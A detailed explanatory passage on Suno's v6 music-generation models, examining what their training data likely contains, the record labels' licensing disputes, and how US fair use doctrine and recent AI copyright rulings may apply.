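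The union relies on a clause in its labour agreement with the record companies that, by its account, requires them to pay musicians when a recording is put to a new use. Universal and Warner both deny that the clause requires payment here, and Universal argues that the agreement sets no rate for AI training. That is a serious problem for the union, although the musicians may still be owed something without an agreed rate. In its 4 September opposition to the companies' motions to dismiss, the union maintained that the musicians had not been paid, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians' union files opposition to Universal and Warner motions to dismiss*. The suit is against the labels, so a union victory would not by itself revive the claims that Warner gave up against Suno.

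### Why Universal and Sony have not signed

Universal's main public objection is that users can take songs out of Suno. Universal prefers what it calls a "walled garden", a service where people can make and hear AI music but cannot download it or release it elsewhere.

Universal introduced this arrangement when it settled with Udio in October 2025. Udio gave users 48 hours to retrieve their songs, then disabled downloads. It has since signed licences with Warner, the publisher Kobalt and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels. Udio also promised to change its product. According to Complete Music Update's *Suno unveils upgrade developed with "music industry partners"* (2026), it in effect offered to replace its general song generator with a service for remixing participating artists' music, whereas Suno wants to offer remixes alongside its generator.

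Michael Nash, Universal's chief digital officer, argued that a service with open downloads uses artists' music and brands to make songs that then compete with those artists on Spotify and elsewhere. Asked whether this was why Universal had no deal with Suno, he said the litigation meant he had to be careful, but hinted that the answer was yes. Paul Sinclair, Suno's chief music officer, replied with an argument for "open studios" and said that streaming as we know it would not exist if the industry had locked music into closed systems. Music Business Worldwide's *Universal and Suno are in a PR battle over 'walled gardens'* reports both men's remarks.

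Nash's argument works best for remixes of a named artist, because an ordinary Suno song does not carry anyone's brand. But ordinary songs can still compete for listeners and royalties, and Universal's chairman, Lucian Grainge, has warned about "AI slop" on streaming services. The download limits don't remove that objection, because a subscriber can still release 20 or 60 songs a month.

Kyncl thinks closing Suno would drive its users to unlicensed open-source models in places where the labels cannot sue. Udio's experience partly supports him. Many frustrated users left when Udio blocked downloads, the Associated Press reported in WBUR's *Mass.-based AI song generator startup Suno angered the music industry* (2026), though it did not report where they went. Warner has licensed both services, so it will earn something whichever approach succeeds.

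Universal and Sony also negotiated with Suno, but the Financial Times reported in April 2026 that the talks had stalled because the two companies rejected Suno's way of distributing AI-generated music. One person involved said there was "no path forward with the current proposal", according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno's licensing talks with major labels in limbo with 'no path forward'*. Suno's download limits came four months later and did not produce a deal with either company.

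Sony must have concerns beyond downloads, because it is still suing Udio, which no longer allows them. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* interprets Sony's strategy as a bet that a court ruling on fair use will set the industry standard. A ruling that training requires permission would let Sony ask a higher price from every AI music company. If the court found the training lawful, Sony would have much less to sell, while Warner would already have a contract.

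## What is v6 trained on, and can outsiders check?

Suno had no licence from Universal or Sony when it launched v6, so it had to either build the new models without their recordings or repeat the copying that the two labels were suing over. Jack Brody says Suno did not use the recordings. Nearly everything else outsiders know about the v6 data also comes from Suno, mostly from Brody's short remarks to reporters around the launch. Shulman did not mention training data in his launch post.

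### What the statements commit Suno to

Brody's claim that Suno trained v6 "from the ground up" is about the model's weights, and a developer can start from random weights and still train on the same recordings as before. The phrase also doesn't specify which parts of the system Suno rebuilt. Developers can reuse an encoder across several generations of models, and if Suno kept one that had learned to compress sound from the old recordings, part of v6 would still derive from them.

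Brody told Engadget that the new set of data "differs from" the old one, which would be true if Suno had added or removed a single recording. He came closer to saying that the two sets have nothing in common when he told The Verge that the new set "does not include the same data" as the old one, according to *Suno releases its first AI music model made with record industry help*, a summary by the news aggregator AInauten. But that could also mean only that the two sets are not identical.

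The stronger claim is almost certainly false if it refers to recordings. Suno says its old data included essentially all music of reasonable quality on the open internet, and Warner has now licensed recordings for v6. Unless Warner supplied only obscure or unreleased material, many of the same recordings must be in both collections. The claim could still be true of files, because the files Warner supplies are different from the ones Suno took from the internet, even when they contain the same recording.

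This overlap does not harm Suno's position on v6, since Suno now has Warner's permission. It matters more whether the new collection contains anything Suno has no permission to use. Brody told Music Business Worldwide that the data "doesn't include data from Universal or Sony", which is his most useful statement on this point because it rules out something specific. He presumably meant recordings the two companies own, not just files they supplied, since they had supplied none and the narrower claim would hardly have reassured anyone.

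But Universal and Sony also publish songs. Warner's labels release recordings of songs by writers signed to Universal's or Sony's publishing companies, so the v6 data very probably includes compositions that Universal or Sony controls at least in part. Brody's statement makes sense for sound recordings but is doubtful for compositions.

It also leaves out independent labels and musicians who release their own work. They have to rely on Brody's general description of v6's sources, which lists licensed data, user data and the team's accumulated learning about what users want. If that list is complete, Suno used no scraped commercial recordings for v6. AInauten's summary called it unclear whether the v6 data was completely free of "dubiously obtained content". That doubt is fair, because Brody never explicitly said that Suno had permission for everything.

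### Which licensed music was in v6 at launch

Reports of the launch differ on whether v6 was trained on BMG's music. MusicRadar wrote that the training data included recordings from Warner and BMG. Axios wrote that Suno had trained v6 on licensed Warner music and user data, and that music from BMG, Believe and TuneCore was "now being added". Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it had begun adding BMG's music.

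The dates support Axios's account. At the launch, BMG's deal was four weeks old and Believe's was a day old. Training a large model usually takes weeks or months, followed by tuning and testing. Believe's music therefore cannot have played any real part in the launch version, and BMG's can have entered only late, unless BMG delivered it before signing. Music Week's *Suno rolls out new generation of AI music models* also used the future tense, reporting that music by participating Believe and TuneCore artists "will be included". The licensed part of the data at launch was therefore mainly or entirely Warner's.

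Suno has not explained how it adds music to a model already running. It could continue training from the existing v6 weights with the new recordings mixed in, or train a new version from scratch and replace the old one. Either way, the name v6 would refer to different weights at different times, so anyone who tests v6 would need to record the date.

Removing music from a trained model is harder than adding it. If an artist who joined through TuneCore later withdrew, Suno could delete the files at once, but their effect on the model's weights would remain until Suno trained a replacement without those files. Suno and Believe have not said what happens in that case.

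Warner's catalogue of well over a million songs is also small compared with the tens of millions of recordings in the old collection. Even if Warner supplied all of it, Suno probably had far less licensed commercial music for v6 at launch than unlicensed music for v5.5. User data, the other part of the training data, is therefore more important than it first appears.

### What Suno means by user data

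Suno told Music Business Worldwide that the user data in v6 records which of two generated versions a user prefers, and does not include audio that users uploaded.

Suno did not specify those signals, but its *Privacy Notice* (2024) suggests what they could be. Under the notice, the company logs playback, downloads, search terms, likes and comments, and may use this activity to train its models. Downloads have probably become a better signal since Suno began to limit them, because a subscriber is unlikely to use one on the worse version.

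Suno's users have given it permission to train on much more than their preferences. Under the terms of service in effect since 3 September, they grant Suno a "perpetual, irrevocable" licence over their "Content". This covers the material they submit and the songs Suno generates for them, all of which Suno may use to improve its AI models. A subscriber who owns a generated song therefore still lets Suno train on it. The privacy policy has a similar clause. According to ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, which tracks changes in companies' terms, Suno had extended that clause to users' chats with the service by June 2026.

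Users also promise in the terms that Suno can use their submissions without getting permission from, or paying, anyone else. ConductAtlas' *Suno Terms of Service* quotes the clause, which covers training as well as making songs. If a user uploads a record label's recording without the right to license it, the label can still sue Suno for copying it. At most, the promise gives Suno a claim against the user.

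Suno screens uploads to prevent this, but the screening cannot catch recordings missing from the database. If Suno trained v6 on uploads, some unlicensed music very likely got into the training data. Suno's statement that it used preference data instead is therefore important. The broad terms do not contradict that statement, since companies often reserve rights they do not use.

### What a model learns from one preference

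Suppose a user asks for a slow piano ballad about leaving home and gets two versions. In version A the voice is clear and the chorus builds, while in version B a metallic hiss covers the singer. The user plays A to the end and downloads it, but stops B after ten seconds. Suno can then record A as the preferred version for this request.

In the standard method, the developer uses such records to train a separate reward model, which learns to predict what users will choose. It listens to each version, so to speak, by processing the audio or its codes, and gives it a score r. The two scores imply a probability that the user prefers A:

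P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Say the reward model starts by giving A a score of 0.2 and B a score of 0.5. The formula then gives A, the version that won, only a 43% chance of winning. The training program computes the loss, −ln P, which is 0.85 here, and adjusts the reward model's weights to raise A's score and lower B's. If the scores become 0.6 and 0.1, A's chance rises to 62% and the loss falls to 0.47.

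A single pair cannot show whether the user preferred A for its clear voice, its chorus or a lyric they happened to like. But over millions of pairs, incidental preferences mostly cancel out, and the reward model learns that listeners dislike hiss. The music model then generates new songs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring songs more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, because the music model may otherwise exploit quirks in the scores. For instance, if users tend to prefer the louder of two versions, it might learn to make everything loud. Suno may use a variant of this method.

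Preferences can improve a model that already makes music, but they cannot teach a model to make music from scratch. A choice between two songs contains at most one bit of information, while a three-minute MP3 of ordinary quality contains about 23 million bits. A model with random weights would produce only noise, and knowing which of two noise clips somebody preferred would not teach it how a piano sounds. Suno must therefore have trained v6 on a great deal of actual audio before tuning it on preferences.

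Preference data also normally includes audio, because the reward model has to process versions A and B to score them. The developer therefore needs to keep both songs along with the user's choice. Before September 2026, the earlier models generated those songs. Suno's assurance that it did not use "audio uploaded by users" does not exclude these songs, since users did not upload them.

A developer can use the old songs only to train the reward model, which then scores songs that v6 has generated, or it can train v6 directly on the versions users preferred. In the second method, v6 learns to predict the codes of those versions one by one, as it does with a Warner recording. This would transfer much more from the earlier models, and it is close to what Universal and Sony allege in the September 2026 case. *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026)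 describes the allegation as a claim that Suno found a roundabout way to train on unlicensed music.

### Suno's disclosure under California law

The most detailed description of Suno's training data is its *CA AB 2013 Disclosure*. California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to describe their training data on their websites. In the disclosure as it stood in early December 2026, Suno states that it trains its models on user Content as defined in its terms of service, records of user activity and "certain other licensed content". It puts the total at over 100 million music audio files with accompanying text, and adds that it uses synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model.

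This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the user data consists only of preferences, because Suno defines User Content to include uploads and generated songs. However, the disclosure covers all of Suno's generative music and video models, so it may partly reflect the custom models that subscribers tune on their own tracks. Suno trains those on uploads, whatever it used for v6. Similarly, the synthetic data may include text, because Suno lists descriptions written by large language models among its sources.

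Neither explanation accounts for 100 million audio files. Warner could have supplied a few million at most by its own figures, and Believe's and BMG's music was only starting to arrive at launch. Generated songs could easily make up the difference. Suno makes two versions per request, so 100 million songs would take 50 million requests, fewer than one for each person who has used the service. Suno also writes in the disclosure that the volume of available data is consistent with the number of outputs users have generated. If the disclosure describes v6, most of the audio files in v6's training data are probably songs that the earlier models made.

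The page is undated and does not name v6, so the figure may not describe the new data. It could include data for models that Suno has since retired, or count each song several times, for example as separate vocal and drum tracks. But there are good reasons to think it does describe the new data. Suno trained its earlier models on "tens of millions" of recordings, which normally means fewer than 100 million. Georg Kucsko, Suno's chief technology officer, told the court that the exact size of that older collection had never been public, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno moves to keep size of its AI training data sealed*. So it would be odd for Suno to publish even a rounded version of that number on its help pages.

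The list of sources also suggests this. The disclosure doesn't mention music from the open internet, which was the main source for the earlier models. Suno does disclose open-internet sources for its speech models, such as Bark. Its separate *CA AB 2013 Disclosure (Text to Speech)* states that Suno trained them on millions of audio files from the open internet and used no synthetic data. The only publicly available audio Suno lists on the music page is a set of instrument samples for certain MIDI features, which it says went into a model that does not generate music.

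The disclosure therefore supports Brody's main claim, that Suno did not train the current models on scraped commercial recordings, whether newly collected or reused. A false statement about this would also be very risky for a company with several lawsuits pending. But the disclosure undermines the impression that the rest of the data was clicks and likes.

### How v6 could improve without the two largest catalogues

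Suno calls v6 its best model yet, although it lost access to the music of Universal and Sony. Asked how that was possible, Brody told Music Business Worldwide that much of what makes the models better is "actually not the data". He credited research, model design and tuning on user preferences.

This is plausible up to a point. The better audio compression that first encouraged Suno's founders, for example, used no new recordings. Preference tuning can also remove faults, such as hiss or a rushed ending, that listeners notice long before they notice that the model is weak at 1970s soul. And a model trained on a few million good pop songs may gain little from having thirty million.

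Kucsko's statement to the court had a different emphasis, saying that the size of the old collection reflected strategic judgments about performance, including "the exact volume of data required" for a high-quality model. Both men may be right, since data can be essential even if it isn't why one generation of models beats the last. But if the volume of data is valuable enough to hide from competitors, Suno could hardly have replaced tens of millions of recordings with Warner's catalogue and clever engineering alone.

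Training on songs generated by the earlier models would help explain the improvement. Developers of other kinds of AI often train a new model on an older one's outputs, a technique called distillation. The new model can acquire much of the older one's ability without seeing the original data. If Suno kept only the versions that users preferred, the new model would also learn from better examples than the old model's average output. This possibility was not in Brody's answer, but it would fit the figure of 100 million files.

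Shulman's post includes no listening test or measurements to support Suno's claim of higher quality, or its claim that v6-mini gives better and faster results than any free model on any other music platform. A fair test would give v6 and v5.5 the same prompts and ask listeners to choose between the songs without knowing which model made which. With 1,000 independent choices, a 55% to 45% result would be outside the margin of error of about three percentage points. Outsiders can no longer run this test properly because Suno has switched off v5.5. They can still enter the prompts from their saved v5.5 songs into v6, but people tend to save their best songs, so the comparison would favor v5.5.

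### What the disclosure laws require

The Next Web noted on launch day that Suno had not said which catalogues it used, how much material it took from them or how it trained the models. The California disclosure adds little. It omits the hours of audio, the split between licensed and generated music, and the partners' names. Suno also says that its data may be in the public domain, open source or protected by intellectual property rights, but those categories cover practically any data.

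AB 2013 requires little more. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), the statute lists 12 categories of required information but accepts a "high-level summary". In their first disclosures, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic identified the specific datasets used to train its models. Suno's count of over 100 million files is at least informative by that standard.

According to Mondaq, developers must post the disclosure before they release a system and update it whenever they substantially modify the system. A new generation of models trained from scratch surely qualifies. But Suno's disclosure page has no date or model names, so readers cannot tell whether Suno revised it for v6.

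The European Union goes somewhat further. Its AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of its training content using an official template, partly so that copyright holders can exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The duty applies to any model offered in the EU, even one trained elsewhere, as Music Business Worldwide explained in a guide to the rules. Suno does not appear to have published such a summary. It may not have to, because the Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and a song generator arguably performs only one.

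Even with a published summary, a rightsholder would depend on the provider's honesty. According to the European Commission's *Recital 108* page, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, checks whether a provider has met the duty but does not go through the training data work by work.

### How outsiders could test the data

Outsiders could repeat the prompt tests that the labels used on the earlier models. If v6 reproduced a singer's peculiar phrasing from a Universal record, or a producer's audio signature, that would suggest the recording had influenced it. But the influence might have come through songs generated by the earlier models, or through a licensed Warner recording by the same producer. A test that found no match would prove even less, because Suno's filters block some requests and a model cannot reproduce most of the recordings it learned from.

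A more sensitive method is membership inference, which looks for signs that a model was trained on a particular recording. The tester compares the model's loss on that recording with its loss on similar recordings that cannot have been in the training data, such as songs released after training ended. An unusually low loss suggests that the model was trained on the recording. But computing the loss requires the probabilities that v6 assigns to each code, and Suno's users receive only finished audio.

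Suno's partners may know more about the training data than outsiders do. Warner chose the recordings it supplied, so it can at least identify those. Because the contracts are unpublished, outsiders do not know whether they allow Warner, BMG or Believe to inspect the rest.

The best available test is the fingerprint search that Universal and Sony have already run on the old data. Repeating it on the v6 collection would settle Brody's claim about the two companies fairly conclusively, at least for their recordings. It would not detect songs generated by Suno's earlier models, because those have no match among commercial recordings. To find them, the labels' experts would need to compare the files with Suno's library of generated songs or obtain the records of how Suno assembled the data.

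The labels can seek this evidence in the September 2026 case, where the v6 data is directly at issue. A pause in that case would probably delay the process.

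## Was training the earlier models fair use, and does v6 affect the answer?

Section 107 of the US copyright statute lists four factors for deciding whether unlicensed copying is fair use: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied, and the effect on the work's market or value. A judge weighs the four together instead of counting how many favour each side. Suno has to prove fair use because it is relying on the defence.

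The Supreme Court held in Google v. Oracle (2021) that fair use is ultimately a legal question for the judge, though a jury may have to settle disputed facts first. So Judge Saylor may decide it himself after the two sides file their motions in 2027. No court above his has ruled on AI training. Trial judges in California and Delaware and the federal appeals court in Philadelphia (the Third Circuit) have, but Judge Saylor sits in Massachusetts and does not have to follow them.

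### Do generated songs have a different purpose from recordings?

The first factor favours transformative uses, which add something new and have a different purpose from the original. Suno argues that its training qualifies because the public never hears the copies and the finished model makes new songs. Complete Music Update reported that Suno's lawyers called this "quintessential fair use" in their September 2026 answer. They have also cited two 2025 rulings about books, Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*.

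In Bartz, three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, for copying their books. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and had also downloaded more than seven million pirated copies. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but let the claims over pirated copies proceed towards trial, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Right to Use Copyrighted Books to Train AI Models* (2025) reports. He compared the model to a reader who learns from books and then writes something different. The authors had not claimed that Claude's output infringed their books. He held that the permanent library of pirated books was a separate use and not a fair one, and Anthropic later settled that claim for $1.5 billion.

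Suno's case resembles Bartz in one important way, since Universal and Sony do not claim in the 2024 case that Suno's outputs infringe their recordings. But in their *First Amended Complaint*, they reserve that claim in case discovery shows that outputs "directly or indirectly recapture" parts of the recordings.

To argue that the purpose of Suno's use weighs against fair use, the labels rely on the Supreme Court's decision in Warhol v. Goldsmith (2023). Andy Warhol had based a portrait of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed the portrait to a magazine for an issue about Prince. The magazine could have used Goldsmith's photograph for the same purpose, and the Court held that this shared commercial purpose counted against fair use. The labels say the same is true of generated songs, which people play for entertainment just as they play records.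 Suno advertised v3 as making "radio-quality music" and encouraged subscribers to release their songs. The labels add that Suno earns more as it generates more songs.

Suno and the labels both describe the purpose accurately, but Suno is describing the training step and the labels the product. The Third Circuit had to choose between similar descriptions in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, the first appeal over AI training.

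Ross Intelligence was a start-up that built a search engine for lawyers to compete with Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Judge Montgomery-Reeves's opinion in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2026) describes how Ross trained the search engine. A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. The writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, short summaries of points of law written by its editors. The search engine learned from these memos which passages answer which questions. Its users saw only passages from court opinions, which are in the public domain, and not the headnotes.

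In *Memorandum Opinion*, Bibas (2025) rejected Ross's fair use defence, revising his 2023 decision, which had left most of the case to a jury. The Third Circuit affirmed his ruling on 29 September 2026. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court accepted that using Westlaw's headnotes only in training was "arguably" a slightly different purpose. But Westlaw and Ross both used them to help people find relevant law, so the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best".

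This reasoning is a serious problem for Suno, because Ross's copies were also hidden from the public. If Judge Saylor focuses on the product rather than the training, as the Third Circuit did, he will compare the songs Suno generates with the songs it copied.

Suno can point out that Ross's system generated nothing. The Third Circuit "went out of its way" to say that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Bibas had limited his ruling in the same way, as the law firm Jenner & Block noted in *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. Before the appeal hearing, Jahner (2026) added in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the headnotes were not very creative and that Ross competed more directly with Westlaw than most AI developers do with the people whose work they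 copy. The headnotes' low creativity doesn't help Suno, though, because recordings are far more creative.

Advocates disagreed about the appeal decision. Madigan (2026) wrote *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rightsholders. In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance called the decision a disservice to fair use and argued that the court had also misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The merger argument matters little for Suno, because a song can be recorded in many ways.

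The US Copyright Office released a pre-publication version of its report on generative AI training in May 2025. It concluded that training a model on sound recordings to generate new ones is modestly transformative at best, because the new recordings satisfy the same desire for entertainment as the originals. It considered training a model to remove distortion from recordings more transformative. The report does not bind any court, but a judge who finds it persuasive may follow it.

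The labels therefore have a better argument about purpose than the plaintiffs had in Bartz. A language model can write computer code or explain a tax form, neither of which competes with a novel. Suno trained its models on music so that they would make music. Suno's best answer is that its models generate new music instead of repeating the recordings they learned from, while Ross's search engine could not generate anything new.

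### Creative works copied in full

The second factor, the nature of the work, clearly favours the labels because recorded music is highly creative. But it is rarely decisive. Alsup counted it against Anthropic and still found the training fair.

The third factor is the amount copied. Suno copied entire recordings, and the labels cite the Second Circuit's 2015 ruling on Google Books for the principle that copying small amounts is more likely to be fair. But Google won that case even though it scanned entire books, because its search tool needed the full text and showed the public only short extracts. Suno can make a similar argument, because a model probably needs to learn from entire songs to write a four-minute song with verses, a chorus and an ending.

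The judges in the Ross case disagreed about this factor. Bibas counted it in Ross's favour because no headnotes appeared in the search results, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. On appeal, Ross pointed out that it had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. But Brinsa writes that the Third Circuit held that each headnote was a complete work and that Ross had copied more than it needed, since the court opinions themselves were free to use.

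Whether Suno copied too much depends on whether training a song generator is a transformative use. If it is, copying entire songs may be reasonable, but otherwise Suno can hardly justify copying tens of millions of them.

### Market harm without copied songs

The fourth factor is probably the most important for Suno. A generated song can harm the market for a recording by reproducing it, but a different song may also harm that market by competing with the recording. Judge Vince Chhabria examined the second possibility, known as market dilution, in Kadrey v. Meta, two days after the Bartz ruling.

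Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Chhabria agreed with Alsup that the training was highly transformative. He also found no meaningful threat that Llama would reproduce the books, since even prompts designed to extract them produced no more than about 50 words from any one book. But he thought a model that could quickly generate endless competing works could seriously damage the market for the books it was trained on, and that this would often be enough to defeat fair use.

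Meta won anyway, because the authors had barely raised the dilution argument and had offered no meaningful evidence for it. Chhabria wrote that his decision meant only that these authors had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's training was lawful. Suno cites the case, which helps it on the first fair use factor but also contains the best judicial statement of the labels' theory on the fourth.

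Alsup had rejected that theory. He compared complaints about competing books from an AI model to complaints that teaching children to write well would lead to more books. Chhabria thought this was a bad comparison because a schoolchild cannot produce millions of books. The Copyright Office had taken the same general approach as Chhabria a month before he ruled, while acknowledging that no court had yet applied the fourth factor this way.

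Universal and Sony have already made the dilution argument in their *First Amended Complaint*. They say that Suno could overrun the market with machine-made songs, and they quote an open letter from artists warning that AI music will "dilute the royalty pools". Many streaming services put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it by plays. If the pool is R, human recordings have h plays and AI songs have a plays, then the owners of the human recordings receive:

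R × h / (h + a)

If listeners play 98 human recordings for every two AI songs, the owners of the human recordings receive 98% of the pool instead of all of it. They lose that 2% even if no AI song resembles any particular recording. But if AI songs attract new subscribers, R grows and may make up for some of the loss.

The labels will need evidence of plays to show how large the effect is. They say some Suno songs have been streamed more than five million times, but give no total. Upload counts, such as Deezer's 60,000 AI tracks a day, are weak evidence of lost royalties, because a song that nobody plays takes nothing from the royalty pool.

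Some of Chhabria's reasoning also makes the argument harder for Universal and Sony. He expected AI books to displace the work of famous authors less than that of unknown ones, and the two companies say their recordings include most of the world's commercially valuable ones. A listener who wants a particular star may not accept a substitute, whereas someone who wants quiet piano music for studying probably will. The royalty pool partly weakens this objection, because every play of an AI song reduces the value of all other plays, including plays of a star's records.

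The labels may find it easier to prove lost licensing deals. They argue that an advertiser, for example, could generate a soundalike "at virtually no cost" instead of licensing a recording. Emails or testimony from companies that switched would be direct evidence, but the complaint names no such companies.

Suno can answer that section 114 lets a hired band compete with a record by imitating it, so the label arguably has no right to be free of such competition. The labels can reply, following Chhabria's reasoning, that the band does not copy millions of recordings to learn how, and that the fourth factor is about the effects of such copying. Another judge could reasonably prefer Suno's answer, since Congress deliberately gave recordings narrower protection than compositions.

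The Third Circuit's recent decisions suggest that evidence of market harm will matter a great deal. In April 2026 it held that UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes, had probably made fair use of technical standards when it copied them word for word after they had become part of the law. The law firm Sterne Kessler noted that ASTM, which owns the standards, had failed to prove that UpCodes was taking its market. Thomson Reuters had a stronger case against Ross. Ross's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two products were the same to a user "at some level", and some law firms had switched from Westlaw to Ross.

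### The pending case over song lyrics

No US court has yet decided whether training a music generator on recordings is fair use. The closest case concerns lyrics. In March 2026, Universal's music publishing company and the publishers Concord and ABKCO asked Judge Eumi Lee in California to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and through its outputs (PayAuthors, *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics*, 2026). Anthropic responded in April that the training was fair use and that users were responsible for any outputs containing lyrics (PayAuthors, *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers*, 2026).

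At a daylong hearing on 21 October, Lee appeared open to the fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics generated by Claude might themselves be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. But at another hearing nine days later, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the types of output at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She does not appear to have ruled yet.

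On 4 November a federal judge in California dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 other songs but let them amend the complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The ruling did not decide whether training on lyrics is fair use.

Even a final ruling from Lee would have limited value for Suno's case. The publishers' case against Anthropic concerns compositions, not recordings, and Claude is a general language model with many uses besides songwriting. Suno's outputs compete much more directly with its training material, so a win for Anthropic would be of limited help to Suno. If the publishers won, the ruling could rest on outputs that repeat existing lyrics, and Universal and Sony do not allege that Suno's outputs repeat their recordings.

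Other judges may rule before Saylor does. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) counted more than 80 AI copyright suits in February and listed upcoming fair use motions in cases against OpenAI, Stability AI and Nvidia, among others.

### Does v6 prove that a licensing market exists?

The labels also claim a different kind of market harm, the loss of licence fees for AI training. They say in the August complaint that Suno's copying threatens the future market for licensing recordings to AI companies, and that other developers have made such deals. They filed it two weeks before v6 came out, so it is an inference that they will use v6 as proof of that market, though an obvious one now that Suno sells access to a model trained partly on licensed recordings.

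Counting the unpaid fee as harm to the labels is circular because it assumes that Suno needed permission. A lost fee counts as harm only if Suno had to pay it, and Suno had to pay for training only if the training was not fair use. But whether the training was fair use depends partly on whether it harmed the labels.

The same reasoning could defeat almost any fair use. Suppose a critic quotes two lines from a song in a review, and the publisher says it would have charged $500. The publisher has lost $500 only if it had the right to charge for the quotation. If courts always counted such a loss, the fourth factor would favour the copyright owner in every case.

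Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees for this reason. Judge Lee was also cautious when she denied the music publishers a preliminary injunction in March 2025. She wrote that they wanted her to define a market for AI training licences while "the threshold question of fair use remains unsettled" (Brittain, 2025).

Bibas took the opposite view in the Ross case, holding that harm to a potential market for AI training data was enough, even if Thomson Reuters had not sold its headnotes for that purpose. The Third Circuit affirmed the result but, according to Brinsa, decided the fourth factor for Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. The appeal ruling therefore helps the labels more with their argument about competing songs than with their argument about licences.

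An older compromise may be more useful to them. In American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), a scientist at the oil company Texaco had photocopied articles from scientific journals. The Second Circuit recognised the circularity problem and counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Publishers were already selling photocopying licences through a central agency, so the court counted the fees Texaco had not paid. The Copyright Office took a similar position on AI in 2025, when it concluded that an available licensing market should count against unlicensed training.

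Under this test, v6 and the contracts behind it are good evidence for the labels. Universal, Sony and Warner have also licensed their recordings to Klay, an AI music company they had not sued. Suno can object that hardly any such licences existed when it began training in 2023. But a market can be "likely to be developed" before anyone signs a contract, and the later deals suggest that the market for these licences was.

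Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley (2006) is a strong precedent for Suno. A publisher had paid some owners for images in a book about the Grateful Dead, but it couldn't agree on a price with Bill Graham's archive and reproduced the archive's concert posters without a licence. The Second Circuit held that paying some owners did not prevent the publisher from making fair use of other images, and that an owner cannot claim a market for transformative uses merely by offering to license them. Suno could make almost the same argument about Warner and Universal.

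A company may also pay for a licence it turns out not to need. Suppose Suno had estimated a 40% chance of losing to Warner and owing it $500 million. A settlement under $200 million would then have cost less than the expected loss, even if a court would later have found that the training was fair use. These figures are invented, since the price Suno paid is secret. In Campbell v. Acuff-Rose (1994), the Supreme Court similarly noted that the rap group 2 Live Crew might have asked for permission simply to avoid a lawsuit.

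Suno's contracts also cover benefits beyond permission to train, such as the use of participating artists' names and voices. To estimate the value of the training right from the total price, an economist would have to separate out the price of these other benefits.

The licensing argument is therefore weakest when the labels most need it, which is if Judge Saylor finds the earlier training highly transformative. He will then probably disregard the lost licensing fees, as Judges Alsup and Chhabria did. If he finds the training barely transformative, the labels will already have a strong case, and v6 will only add to it.

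### Was the unlicensed copying necessary?

The labels could also use v6 to argue that Suno never needed their recordings. This argument does not depend on a right to charge for training, so it avoids the circularity problem. In the Ross case, the Third Circuit rejected an argument based on software rulings that had allowed copying when it was necessary to make programs work together. Ross could have written its training questions from ten million free court opinions but found it quicker to use the headnotes. Brinsa reports that the court responded that "ease is not a justification for copying".

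If v6 makes better songs without recordings from Universal or Sony, the labels can argue that Suno copied their music in 2023 for convenience. Antonio Rodriguez, an early Suno investor, said the company needed to build its product without "constraints", which would fit that argument.

This use of v6 is again an inference, and it conflicts with the allegation in the *First Amended Complaint* that Suno's models could not have succeeded without the labels' popular recordings. The labels would have to explain why the earlier models needed those recordings and v6 did not.

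The labels' September complaint offers one explanation, that v6 still depends on what the earlier models learned. But if that is true, v6 does not show that Suno could have built a good model from licensed music alone. Courts routinely allow alternative theories, so the labels can plead both, but a jury may find it hard to believe both.

Suno has a similar problem. It could defend the earlier copying as necessary by arguing that the first good models required tens of millions of recordings, and that it could build v6 only because it had already built those models. This would support its fair use defence in the 2024 case but help the labels prove their claim about v6. If Suno instead argues that v6 doesn't depend on the old recordings in any important way, the old copying looks unnecessary.

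Suno could more safely reply that its position in 2026 is a poor guide to its position in 2023. It now has better methods, more money and several years of user preferences, and Warner was not offering it a licence when it started. Suno can explain the difference this way without treating v6 as a copy of anything. The reply does not fully answer the labels, however, because a new company that cannot get a licence is not normally entitled to copy what it wants.

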